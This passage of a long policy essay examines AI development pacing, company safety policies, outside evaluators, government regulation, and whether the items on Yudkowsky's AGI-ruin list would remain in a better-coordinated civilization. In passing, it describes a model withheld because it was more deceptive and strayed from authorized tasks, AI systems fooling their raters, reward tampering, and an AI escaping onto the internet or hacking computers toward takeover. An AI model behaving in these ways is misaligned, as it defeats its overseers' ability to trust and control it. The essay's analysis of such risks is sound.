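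Meanwhile, Anthropic was improving its models at the doubled rate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Amodei published his essay while METR was still examining the company. Amodei can explain the appearance of hypocrisy by answering that if Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals would take the lead and the deadline would hardly move. Every leading company can give the same answer, because none of them sets the deadline by choosing its own pace.

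Competition also makes it harder to tell how much time is left. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that an exact account of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He may be right, but governments then have to decide whether to slow AI down without the best evidence of how fast it is advancing.

The use of AI in AI research is more plainly a choice. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it also says its reports should not be read as an intention to pursue full self-improvement. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold because of what it expects from future models. According to Rodriguez, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to making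 its AI harder to steal and monitoring its own AI development. These measures could make acceleration safer, but they do not require Anthropic to stop accelerating.

A company can sometimes wait without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 28 September) reported that the company had dropped the release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

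The decision delayed an OpenAI product launch, so some delay is possible despite competition. But the delay was short, and it applied to customers' access. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to develop the next model, and this is the use that drives the acceleration. Anthropic's own speed-up is clearest in three models that nobody outside the company could use.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

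In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggests that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model internally to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic has taken some steps towards Amodei's legislative aims on its own.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days is 0.55 to 0.82 of one doubling. A time horizon of 27 hours would grow to roughly 40 to 48 hours over that period. The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the older models. If they worked at 80% of full speed without the new model (an invented figure), a 90-day wait would delay progress by 18 days. The wait would therefore allow time to inspect the model with little loss of progress, but it would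 do little to postpone superintelligence.

Even the 18 days might be unpopular. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Amodei's rule would take away only the newest model, so the loss should be smaller. But the answers show how strongly a company would be tempted to argue that its new model was not "much stronger".

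The rule's effect depends heavily on that phrase. Anthropic finished training three internal models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A 90-day wait for each would have kept the July model out of research until about October, when the company already had two successors. If none of the three was judged much stronger than the one before, the rule would have had no effect, even though the small steps added up.

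Ninety days is also not long for an inspection. METR worked at Anthropic for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, mainly to find out how fast the company was moving. Its estimate was a wide range, and it was quite unsure how to interpret the data. Establishing that a model has no hidden goals is harder. The extra weeks would help most if inspectors had their tests ready before the wait began.

A wait fixed in days has the advantage of mattering more as progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would span 1.1 to 1.6 doublings. Without a rule, faster progress leaves less time to check each model, but a fixed wait would protect that time.

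### What extra time buys

The best argument for delay is that some research has to happen in order. Suppose that alignment needs four years of steps that each depend on the one before, plus other work that would take the present field sixteen years. The total time is then

years = 4 + 16 ÷ (growth in the size of the field)

A field four times as large would need eight years, and one sixteen times as large would need five. Hiring could not bring the total below four years, so if a lethal system is three years away, only delaying it would leave enough time.

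AI weakens this argument because it can make each step faster as well as add workers. Cotra compares the uplift at Anthropic to a time warp in which a researcher gets ten days for every day outside, and doubts that the company could have matched it by hiring any number of people. But some steps would still take as long as before. To learn how an agent behaves on a three-month job, researchers may have to watch it for three months. Outside reviewers and governments also need time to understand a result and agree on what to do about it.

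The main argument against an early delay is that useful alignment work needs stronger models. A pause in 2022 would have given researchers more time with systems that could hardly plan, let alone hide a plan. The automated alignment experiments of 2026 needed agents that did not exist in 2022. On this view, a month with a model just below the dangerous level is worth much more than a month with a weak one, so people should save delays for later.

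Amodei's wait fits this argument well, because it begins when the stronger model exists and researchers can study it. Yudkowsky would object that nobody knows where the dangerous level is and that, according to #13, some problems may not appear until a system has passed it. An early delay would still help with work that doesn't need stronger models, such as securing data centres, writing standards and negotiating with other countries.

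Another worry is that hardware accumulates during a pause. If factories keep making better chips while nobody trains larger models, the first developer to resume can make a big jump, and the gradual progress that Christiano relied on in 2022 disappears. A longer pause allows a bigger jump. At the rates in the table of catch-up times, better chips alone would let a dollar buy about 9% more computing after 90 days and nearly six times as much after five years. If algorithms also improved, the same budget could buy over 500 times as much effective computing after five years.

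The worry is therefore a weak objection to Amodei's proposal, but a strong one to a long pause that does not restrict chips or research. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in small steps after the pause. Chip companies might also invest less if customers could not use their chips for larger models.

Christiano's pause would end when alignment and security were much better, rather than on a particular date. That ties the pause to its purpose, but somebody has to judge when that condition is met, which is hard because the field has trouble recognizing good alignment work. The companies would also have a strong interest in declaring success early.

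### Objections to pacing

Some critics distrust the companies' motives. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable for some parts of the plan, since a rich company can more easily afford mandatory risk assessments and outside testing than a new one can. It is less plausible for the 60-to-90-day wait, which would delay whoever had just built a much stronger model and give others a chance to catch up.

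Others see an agreement to slow down as a cartel. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Customers lose something if companies agree to improve their products more slowly, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements.

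American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation, so companies could ask Congress to impose a delay with much less legal risk than if they arranged one privately. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meanwhile, the legal risk gives each company another reason not to coordinate a slowdown with its rivals.

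Pacing also needs a measure of progress that everyone accepts. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and has published its own figures even though they help competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but points out that the measure covers only the first stage of training and that scores depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. GPT-4, released in early 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, scored about the same, so a limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them.

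## Which items would remain in a civilization that cooperated well?

If companies and governments trusted one another, they could arrange a pause or a waiting period much more easily, but trust would not reveal what was going on inside a neural network. This suggests sorting the items on Yudkowsky's list by whether the danger from each would disappear, weaken or remain if civilization cooperated well and the facts about AI stayed the same.

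The earlier division into technical, institutional and mixed items recorded whether Yudkowsky's arguments depend on what people do. The coordinated-civilization test measures how much those arguments would change if people behaved better. A complaint about researchers might hardly weaken, because people who cooperate perfectly can still be bad at judging research.

### Where the idea comes from

In #43, Yudkowsky contrasts our world with the ones that survive. In the copy that MIRI hosts, he says that many people in those worlds suggest lethal problems that might appear later, and nobody thinks they are special for doing so. Others respond with a plan for solving the problem or a reason why it won't arise. In our world, he says, people shrug and ask how anyone can be sure.

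Yudkowsky had been writing fiction about such a civilization since 2014. *Dath Ilan*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, describes a parallel Earth whose society is "much better at coordination" and has adopted various good policies, although its technology is no more advanced than ours. Yudkowsky introduced it in an April Fool's post, claiming to be an average person from dath ilan with no original ideas. In his later stories, its government learns generations in advance that AGI is dangerous, moves a fifth of its researchers into safety work, and delays building a superintelligence until it can do so correctly.

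Dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional civilization, shows what he thinks cooperation would leave undone, because he gave its people excellent institutions and they still needed generations of work. It is not evidence about what a real civilization could do, since he decides what happens there. It also changes too much for a fair test, which should leave people's abilities as they are. If the average person there is like Yudkowsky, the talent shortage in #39 to #41 disappears for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

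The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), offers a more general version. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
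- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom illustrates this with "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Our present institutions would probably not survive that discovery, but institutions able to prevent its use might. He therefore says that the hypothesis doesn't imply doom, and he treats its truth as an open question. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the term Friendly World Hypothesis for roughly the opposite view, that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up even if our institutions stay as they are.

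Bostrom's hypothesis has the same form as the test, since the technology stays fixed and the outcome depends on the institutions around it. But somebody has to choose to set off an easy nuke, whereas a company could kill everyone with AGI while trying to build a useful product. Perfect policing would stop people from setting off easy nukes, but it would not help a licensed, closely watched and well-meaning laboratory that didn't know how to align its own system.

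### What the test gives

As a first attempt, suppose governments and companies everywhere can agree to wait, can enforce the agreement for as long as they like, and reward researchers for finding the truth. Assume also that they are no smarter than we are and know no more about AI. The table lists thirteen items and whether each would remain under these assumptions.

| Item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
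| #3, the first critical try | Remains | An error with a lethal system is still final, though nobody has to run one by a certain date |
| #4, proliferation | Disappears | More and more actors could afford AGI, but the agreement stops them from building it |
| #5, weak systems are not enough | Disappears | Nobody overtakes the people who stay with weak, safe systems |
| #6, the need for a pivotal act | Disappears | Nobody has a rival builder to stop |
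| #7, no weak pivotal act | Disappears | The claim may still be true, but nobody needs such an act |
| #10, the leap from safe to dangerous conditions | Remains | Builders still have to train in safety and rely on alignment carrying over |
| #13, problems that appear late | Weakens | More people look for the problems early, but weak systems still don't show them naturally |
| #18, no ground truth | Remains | A system can still earn high ratings by fooling its raters |
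| #37, optimism until failure | Weakens | Newcomers listen to warnings, but nobody has lived through a failure with AGI |
| #38, the unproductive field | Weakens | Researchers stop chasing easy papers, but still can't check a method on a superintelligence |
| #40, geniuses from other fields | Weakens | Talented people arrive earlier and study for longer, but still without quick feedback |
| #42, no plan | Disappears | People write a plan, though it may be a bad one |
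| #43, not a surviving world | Disappears | The item describes how our civilization falls short of a better one |

The verdict on #43 is true by definition, so it shouldn't count for much. The other verdicts match the earlier classification only loosely. None of the three technical items disappears, but three of the six institutional ones weaken rather than disappear, because each comes partly from the lack of feedback.

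The verdict on #13 is the most debatable. Yudkowsky grants that people could deliberately produce the late problems early, but he says this would help only if they forecast which problems will appear, produce them in weaker systems, and find solutions there that still work in more capable ones. Cooperation would help with the forecasting and probably with producing the problems. Whether the solutions carry over depends on AI. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one respondent suggested that researchers could already look for early examples of two such problems, reward tampering (a system interferes with the signal that scores it) and goal misgeneralization (a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in situations like its training).

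A patient civilization could also make each new system only slightly stronger than the last, which is how Christiano expects training to go anyway. Smaller steps would probably help with #10, but some system would still be the first to have a real opportunity to kill everyone, and nobody could safely have included that opportunity in its training.

### Why nobody needs a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act starts from the rivals described in #4. If no one else were going to build a lethal AGI, the builders would not have to stop anyone, so they would not need to run the dangerous kind of system described in #9.

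Several of the DeepMind respondents noticed that the items depend on one another. One agreed with #5 "assuming #4", and one agreed with #9 if #5 was true. Another agreed with #7 "with caveats about cooperation", and someone found #6 hard to separate from people's ability to cooperate. The later steps are unsupported if #4 is false.

Even without a pivotal act, a civilization that cooperated well would still need to stop dangerous projects. One respondent thought that humans could end the acute danger without an AGI. A treaty that bound everyone would serve the same purpose as the GPU-burning machine in Yudkowsky's example. If the treaty collapsed, his argument would apply again, possibly to a world with better chips and many more potential builders.

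While the treaty held, people could manage with much weaker AI. Yudkowsky dismisses many alignment proposals in #6 by asking whether they would work on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. A civilization that did not need such a system could accept an alignment method that worked only on systems for designing drugs or inspecting data centres. It might also use these weaker systems to maintain the treaty, since one respondent thought narrow AI could help people cooperate.

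Attempting a pivotal act could also make cooperation harder. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. A government that expected a foreign laboratory to attempt a pivotal act would have a good reason to race. So if enough laboratories believed #6 and acted on it, they could help make #4 true.

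One crux the DeepMind team listed is whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to bring it about. The test cannot settle that, because its premise is that people have managed to cooperate.

### Why the first critical try remains

Even a civilization that cooperated well couldn't correct a mistake that had killed everyone, but cooperation affects how well people can prepare and whether they try. One DeepMind respondent mostly agreed with #3, but thought that getting alignment right the first time might depend heavily on efforts to "throttle capability until we get alignment right". That would be easier for a civilization without a race than for a company with rivals close behind.

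Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first try would have a 10% chance of success today, and that each decade of good research adds 10 percentage points, up to 90%. The chance is 15% if competition forces the try in five years, and 90% if people can wait eighty years. They might well still find a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, in which case they can decline to run the system.

A civilization that cooperated well would face no pressure from rivals, but it would still have reasons to hurry. If a superintelligence could cure most diseases, each decade of waiting would mean a great many preventable deaths, and the old and the sick would have a strong case for accepting more risk.

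Cooperation could also change which systems count as dangerous. Yudkowsky's examples in #3 include a system that gets onto the internet without permission and pays a person to assemble the ingredients of a nanosystem, and one that builds something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked. How capable a system must be to do these things depends partly on how well people guard their laboratories and computers. Nielsen makes a similar point about "recipes for ruin", which are simple, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern. He once thought that whether such recipes exist depends only on the laws of physics and existing technology, but he concluded that other facts about the world matter too. For instance, whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters.

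Bostrom proposes that a small number of closely monitored providers synthesize DNA for everyone. This would obstruct the route in #2, where an AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial firm and gets somebody to mix the resulting proteins. Yudkowsky offers that route only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so he would expect a superintelligence to find another. Good defences might let people run somewhat stronger systems safely, but an error with the strongest ones would be just as final. Defences also complicate the instruction to keep the facts about AI fixed, since the level of capability at which a system becomes lethal depends partly on its surroundings.

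### Would the better worlds survive?

Yudkowsky expects many of the better worlds to die anyway, while Christiano gives the best possible world a very low probability of doom even if alignment is impossible in principle. These sound like opposite views of what good institutions can achieve, but both can be true. In a simplified form,

chance that everyone dies = chance that somebody runs a system able to kill everyone × chance that the attempt to align it fails

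A civilization can survive by making either factor small. The next table uses invented numbers.

| Civilization | Somebody runs such a system | The attempt fails | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless and competitive | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Better at research, but still makes the attempt | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Best possible, with alignment impossible | 2% | 100% | 2% |

Yudkowsky's remark fits the middle row. People in the better worlds are better prepared when they make the attempt, but many of those worlds still fail, and he doesn't say in #43 that their governments have halted AI development. Christiano's remark fits the last row, where people are careful enough not to make an attempt that cannot succeed. Yudkowsky's dath ilan is closer to that row because it delays the attempt.

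People could still disagree about whether a careful civilization would know that it wasn't ready. In Christiano's case where alignment is impossible, a civilization that cooperated well would have no reason to proceed if researchers could show that it was impossible. A flawed solution that convinced everybody would be more dangerous. If the civilization had a one in five chance of accepting such a solution and acting on it, it would have a one in five chance of dying, however united it was.

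A civilization needs accurate beliefs about the danger as well as the ability to act together. Christiano expects our world to lack a strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year. Even a civilization that is excellent at keeping agreements could reach them too late. Anyone applying the test has to say whether "cooperates well" includes noticing the danger in time, because the answer makes a large difference to whether such a civilization would survive.

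### Enough cooperation removes every item

The test's main weakness is that it can give the same result for every item, in which case it can't separate claims about institutions from claims about AI. If a civilization cooperated so well that nobody ever built AGI, none of the 43 items would endanger anyone. That includes #18, although it would still be true that a system could fool its raters. By the same method, one could argue that a car's braking distance is a political matter, because a country that agreed to ban cars would have no road deaths.

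Bostrom's default condition has a related problem. Nielsen observes that its first two features define a civilization mostly by what it lacks. A civilization that no longer lacks governance might have a treaty among a few governments or police in every laboratory, and these would remove different items from the list.

The test is more useful if it adds cooperation in stages and records what changes at each one. In the first stage, the leading developers and their governments stop racing, but nothing restrains smaller actors and research continues as it does now. In the second, funders and employers also reward honest research, including the discovery of flaws in their own plans. The third adds limits on chips, training and dangerous research that governments can enforce worldwide for decades.

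The last column of the table uses the earlier invented example, in which 1,000 researchers have five years before a lethal system exists and a tenth of their effort is useful. Ending the race is assumed to add 3.6 years, the time an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget needed to catch up in the earlier calculation. Honest research raises the useful share to a half, and enforceable limits extend the total time to thirty years.

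| What people manage to do, cumulatively | Items that weaken | Items that disappear | Chance of solving alignment in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | None | 22% |
| The leaders stop racing | #4 to #7 | None | 29% |
| Research becomes honest | #13, #37, #38, #40 | #42, #43 | 56% |
| Governments enforce limits for decades | No others | #4 to #7 | 76% |

Items #3, #10 and #18 remain at every stage. Someone could remove them by making the limits permanent, but would have to say so. The reader could then see that the danger had gone because nobody was building AGI. The percentages also leave out the chance of misapplying a solution on the first critical try. But in the last row, failing to solve alignment in thirty years need not be fatal if people could renew the limits.

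The stages show that #4 is harder to remove than the first table suggests. A truce between the leaders delays the time limit, as Yudkowsky says, but #4 disappears only when governments can also restrain everyone else. Restraining them gets harder as AGI becomes cheaper to build, even if almost everyone wants to cooperate. If five actors could build it and each had a 1% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5%. If 5,000 actors could build it and each was a hundred times less likely to break the agreement, the chance would be about 39%.

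Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment shows how harsh enforcement could eventually become. In the scenario he calls optimistic, governments ban materials such as glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and punish possession severely, sometimes by execution on the spot. Advanced chips are much easier to control, so limits on AI could start with far milder measures. That advantage would shrink if a lethal system eventually needed only a few ordinary computers. A civilization might then reasonably hesitate to enforce the limits, even if all its governments trusted one another.

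The stages don't have to come in this order. A single country could reform its research funding while the race continued, which would remove #42 and weaken #38 without changing #4. Calling all of these items "coordination failures" hides the fact that a few funders could do something about #38, while #4 would require nearly every government to act.

### Grading by political will

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D* grades its scenarios by political will instead. In Plan A, there is enough will for a strong international agreement that slows AI development for around ten years, with heavy investment in safety. In Plan B, the United States government helps American companies gain a longer lead, which leaves perhaps one to three years for safety work. Plan C relies on a leading company willing to use its lead of some months for safety work. In Plan D, the company's leaders take the danger less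 seriously, and a small group of worried employees does what it can. In the fifth scenario, there is no such group.

Plan A resembles the last stage in the table, except that its limits hold for about a decade. Plan B can reduce the pressure between American companies but keeps the race with China, and Plans C and D involve no general agreement. The scheme has no separate step for honest research, but it is more practical because each scenario describes what a particular government, company or group of employees might do. This makes it harder to remove a problem just by imagining better people.

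Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of an AI takeover under Plan A, but this figure does not measure technical difficulty alone, since an agreement can break down or expire before the work is finished. It would still be informative to compare other people's estimates for the same scenarios. Someone whose estimate fell only from 95% in the fifth scenario to 80% under Plan A would accept that institutions matter but think that ten years of good ones would rarely be enough.

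The AI Futures Project's separate Plan A also ends with an attempt to build superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment. The plan would give people much longer to prepare, but #3 would still apply.

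## Have institutions changed enough since 2022 to show that these failures can be fixed?

Several items on Yudkowsky's list wouldn't apply to a civilization that cooperated well, but that doesn't show that ours could learn to cooperate that well. The actions of companies and governments since he posted the list are better evidence of whether it could.

In June 2022, almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, no government had an institute for testing advanced AI, and no leading developer had published a policy on when it would stop training a model because of danger. No American state or federal law dealt with catastrophic risks from AI. The European Commission had drafted an AI Act, but the draft regulated particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and barely covered general-purpose models.

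Almost any activity looks like progress from such a low start, so it helps to fix a standard before looking at the record. A change since 2022 is good evidence that an institutional failure can be repaired if it meets three conditions:

- It binds. Somebody outside the company can enforce it, or breaking it has a serious cost.
- It has survived a conflict with commercial interest.
- It bears on a particular complaint: that nobody has a plan (#42), that nobody can judge the research (#38 and #40), that lethal capabilities will spread (#4), or that time is short (also #4).

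A measure that meets only the third condition may still be useful. But companies and governments adopt cheap measures whether or not they would accept expensive ones, so adopting them is poor evidence of what they will do when safety and profit conflict.

### What governments have done

Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. Both institutes test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, but they depend on companies for access and cannot stop a release. Both governments have since removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

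At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised to define the levels of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels. Nobody could enforce these promises, and two years later the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, one of the sixteen, still had no published framework.

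Executive orders have also proved easy to reverse. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025.

Laws have lasted better. The EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer must assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among these risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

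In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have obliged developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

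The framework a state can enforce may differ from the one a company is known for. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin complains that this document is weaker than the company's own policy and sets no binding rules for internal use of its models. If he is right, a company can satisfy the law while its more ambitious promises remain voluntary.

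Governments can also postpone laws after passing them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect six days before the first of those duties would have applied. The delayed duties cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the delay has little to do with the dangers on Yudkowsky's list. The duties for general-purpose models remained in place.

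The most forceful government action came in June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The order was binding and overrode an obvious commercial interest. Its relevance to the list is less clear, because its stated purpose was national security and suspending a product does not stop its developer from building the next one. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

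### The promise to pause

Company safety frameworks spread quickly after Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar, and notes that legislators in California, New York and the EU built on these documents.

Anthropic's original policy specified the safeguards it had to have in place at each level of capability before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry,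 which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic would wait until its precautions were at least as good as theirs.

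Neither promise covers the situation that Yudkowsky describes in #4 and #5, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. That situation is also the most likely, since leading American developers are often only a few months apart. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it would have that freedom without a policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

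- Its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than safety.
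- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organization, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

A collective-action problem underlies all three. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Yudkowsky makes almost the same argument in #5 to explain why restraint by one actor would not save anybody, whereas Anthropic uses it to justify not promising such restraint.

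Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its constraints to a promise it would break. They also say the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, if that meant an expensive pause. The old promise also had an escape clause, which in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

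Many people had taken the promise to be firmer than that. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Yudkowsky apparently never believed it. Commenters under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discuss a remark, attributed to him, that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed it even slightly. One of them, citing hindsight bias and fallible memory, was reluctant to accept his claim of disbelief without evidence from the time.

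The timing also looks bad. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of misalignment to an acceptable level once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do that work, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. In its defence, Anthropic had just published a voluntary report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the required explanation would have covered.

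The higher threshold had been in place for less than nine months when Anthropic determined in November that it had been met, based on expected future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the determination was about where the research is heading rather than about that model. The old policy firmly required protecting the weights of advanced models against theft by governments, but this is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself has committed to security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

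OpenAI also said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges too, and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The reviewers also found that the published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

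### What the companies kept

The record since February includes some progress as well as retreat. Anthropic kept the safeguards against biological misuse that it had activated in May 2025, which the old policy had pushed it to develop. It also replaced some of its firm requirements with public goals that it grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and comparing it with everything the participants in its bug bounties had found.

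Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model, which it had not promised to do. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the training from November by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a little over a third of the time it takes METR's time horizons to double.

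Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* fairly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Outsiders also can't see whether the company follows its new rule to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. *Same Song, New Ticker* does accept that something changed, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the delay was a weak test of whether a company will put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict, because Anthropic kept releasing products and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the news broke, though index funds had to buy them that day.

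Two other delays were better tests. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed alignment tests. Both companies gave up something valuable for safety, but neither case shows what the company would do if the delay had to last two years.

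### Letting outsiders in

In June 2022, outsiders knew little about AI companies beyond what the companies chose to tell them. The biggest change since then came in October 2026, when Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize in public, but it cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices.

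This was a concession, since Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval.

Access has already led to public disagreement. METR, for example, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed an early-warning threshold that the company said it had not crossed. Outside judges exist to make such independent assessments, and this one partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about judgement. But METR mostly assesses how dangerous a company's models are, and its staff have no special way of knowing whether a line of alignment research will work on a superintelligence.

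The arrangement could still fail in ordinary ways, partly because the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled way to fund such work, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic made a helpful change in April. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer.

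Other companies have made a looser promise. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

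### The people who object

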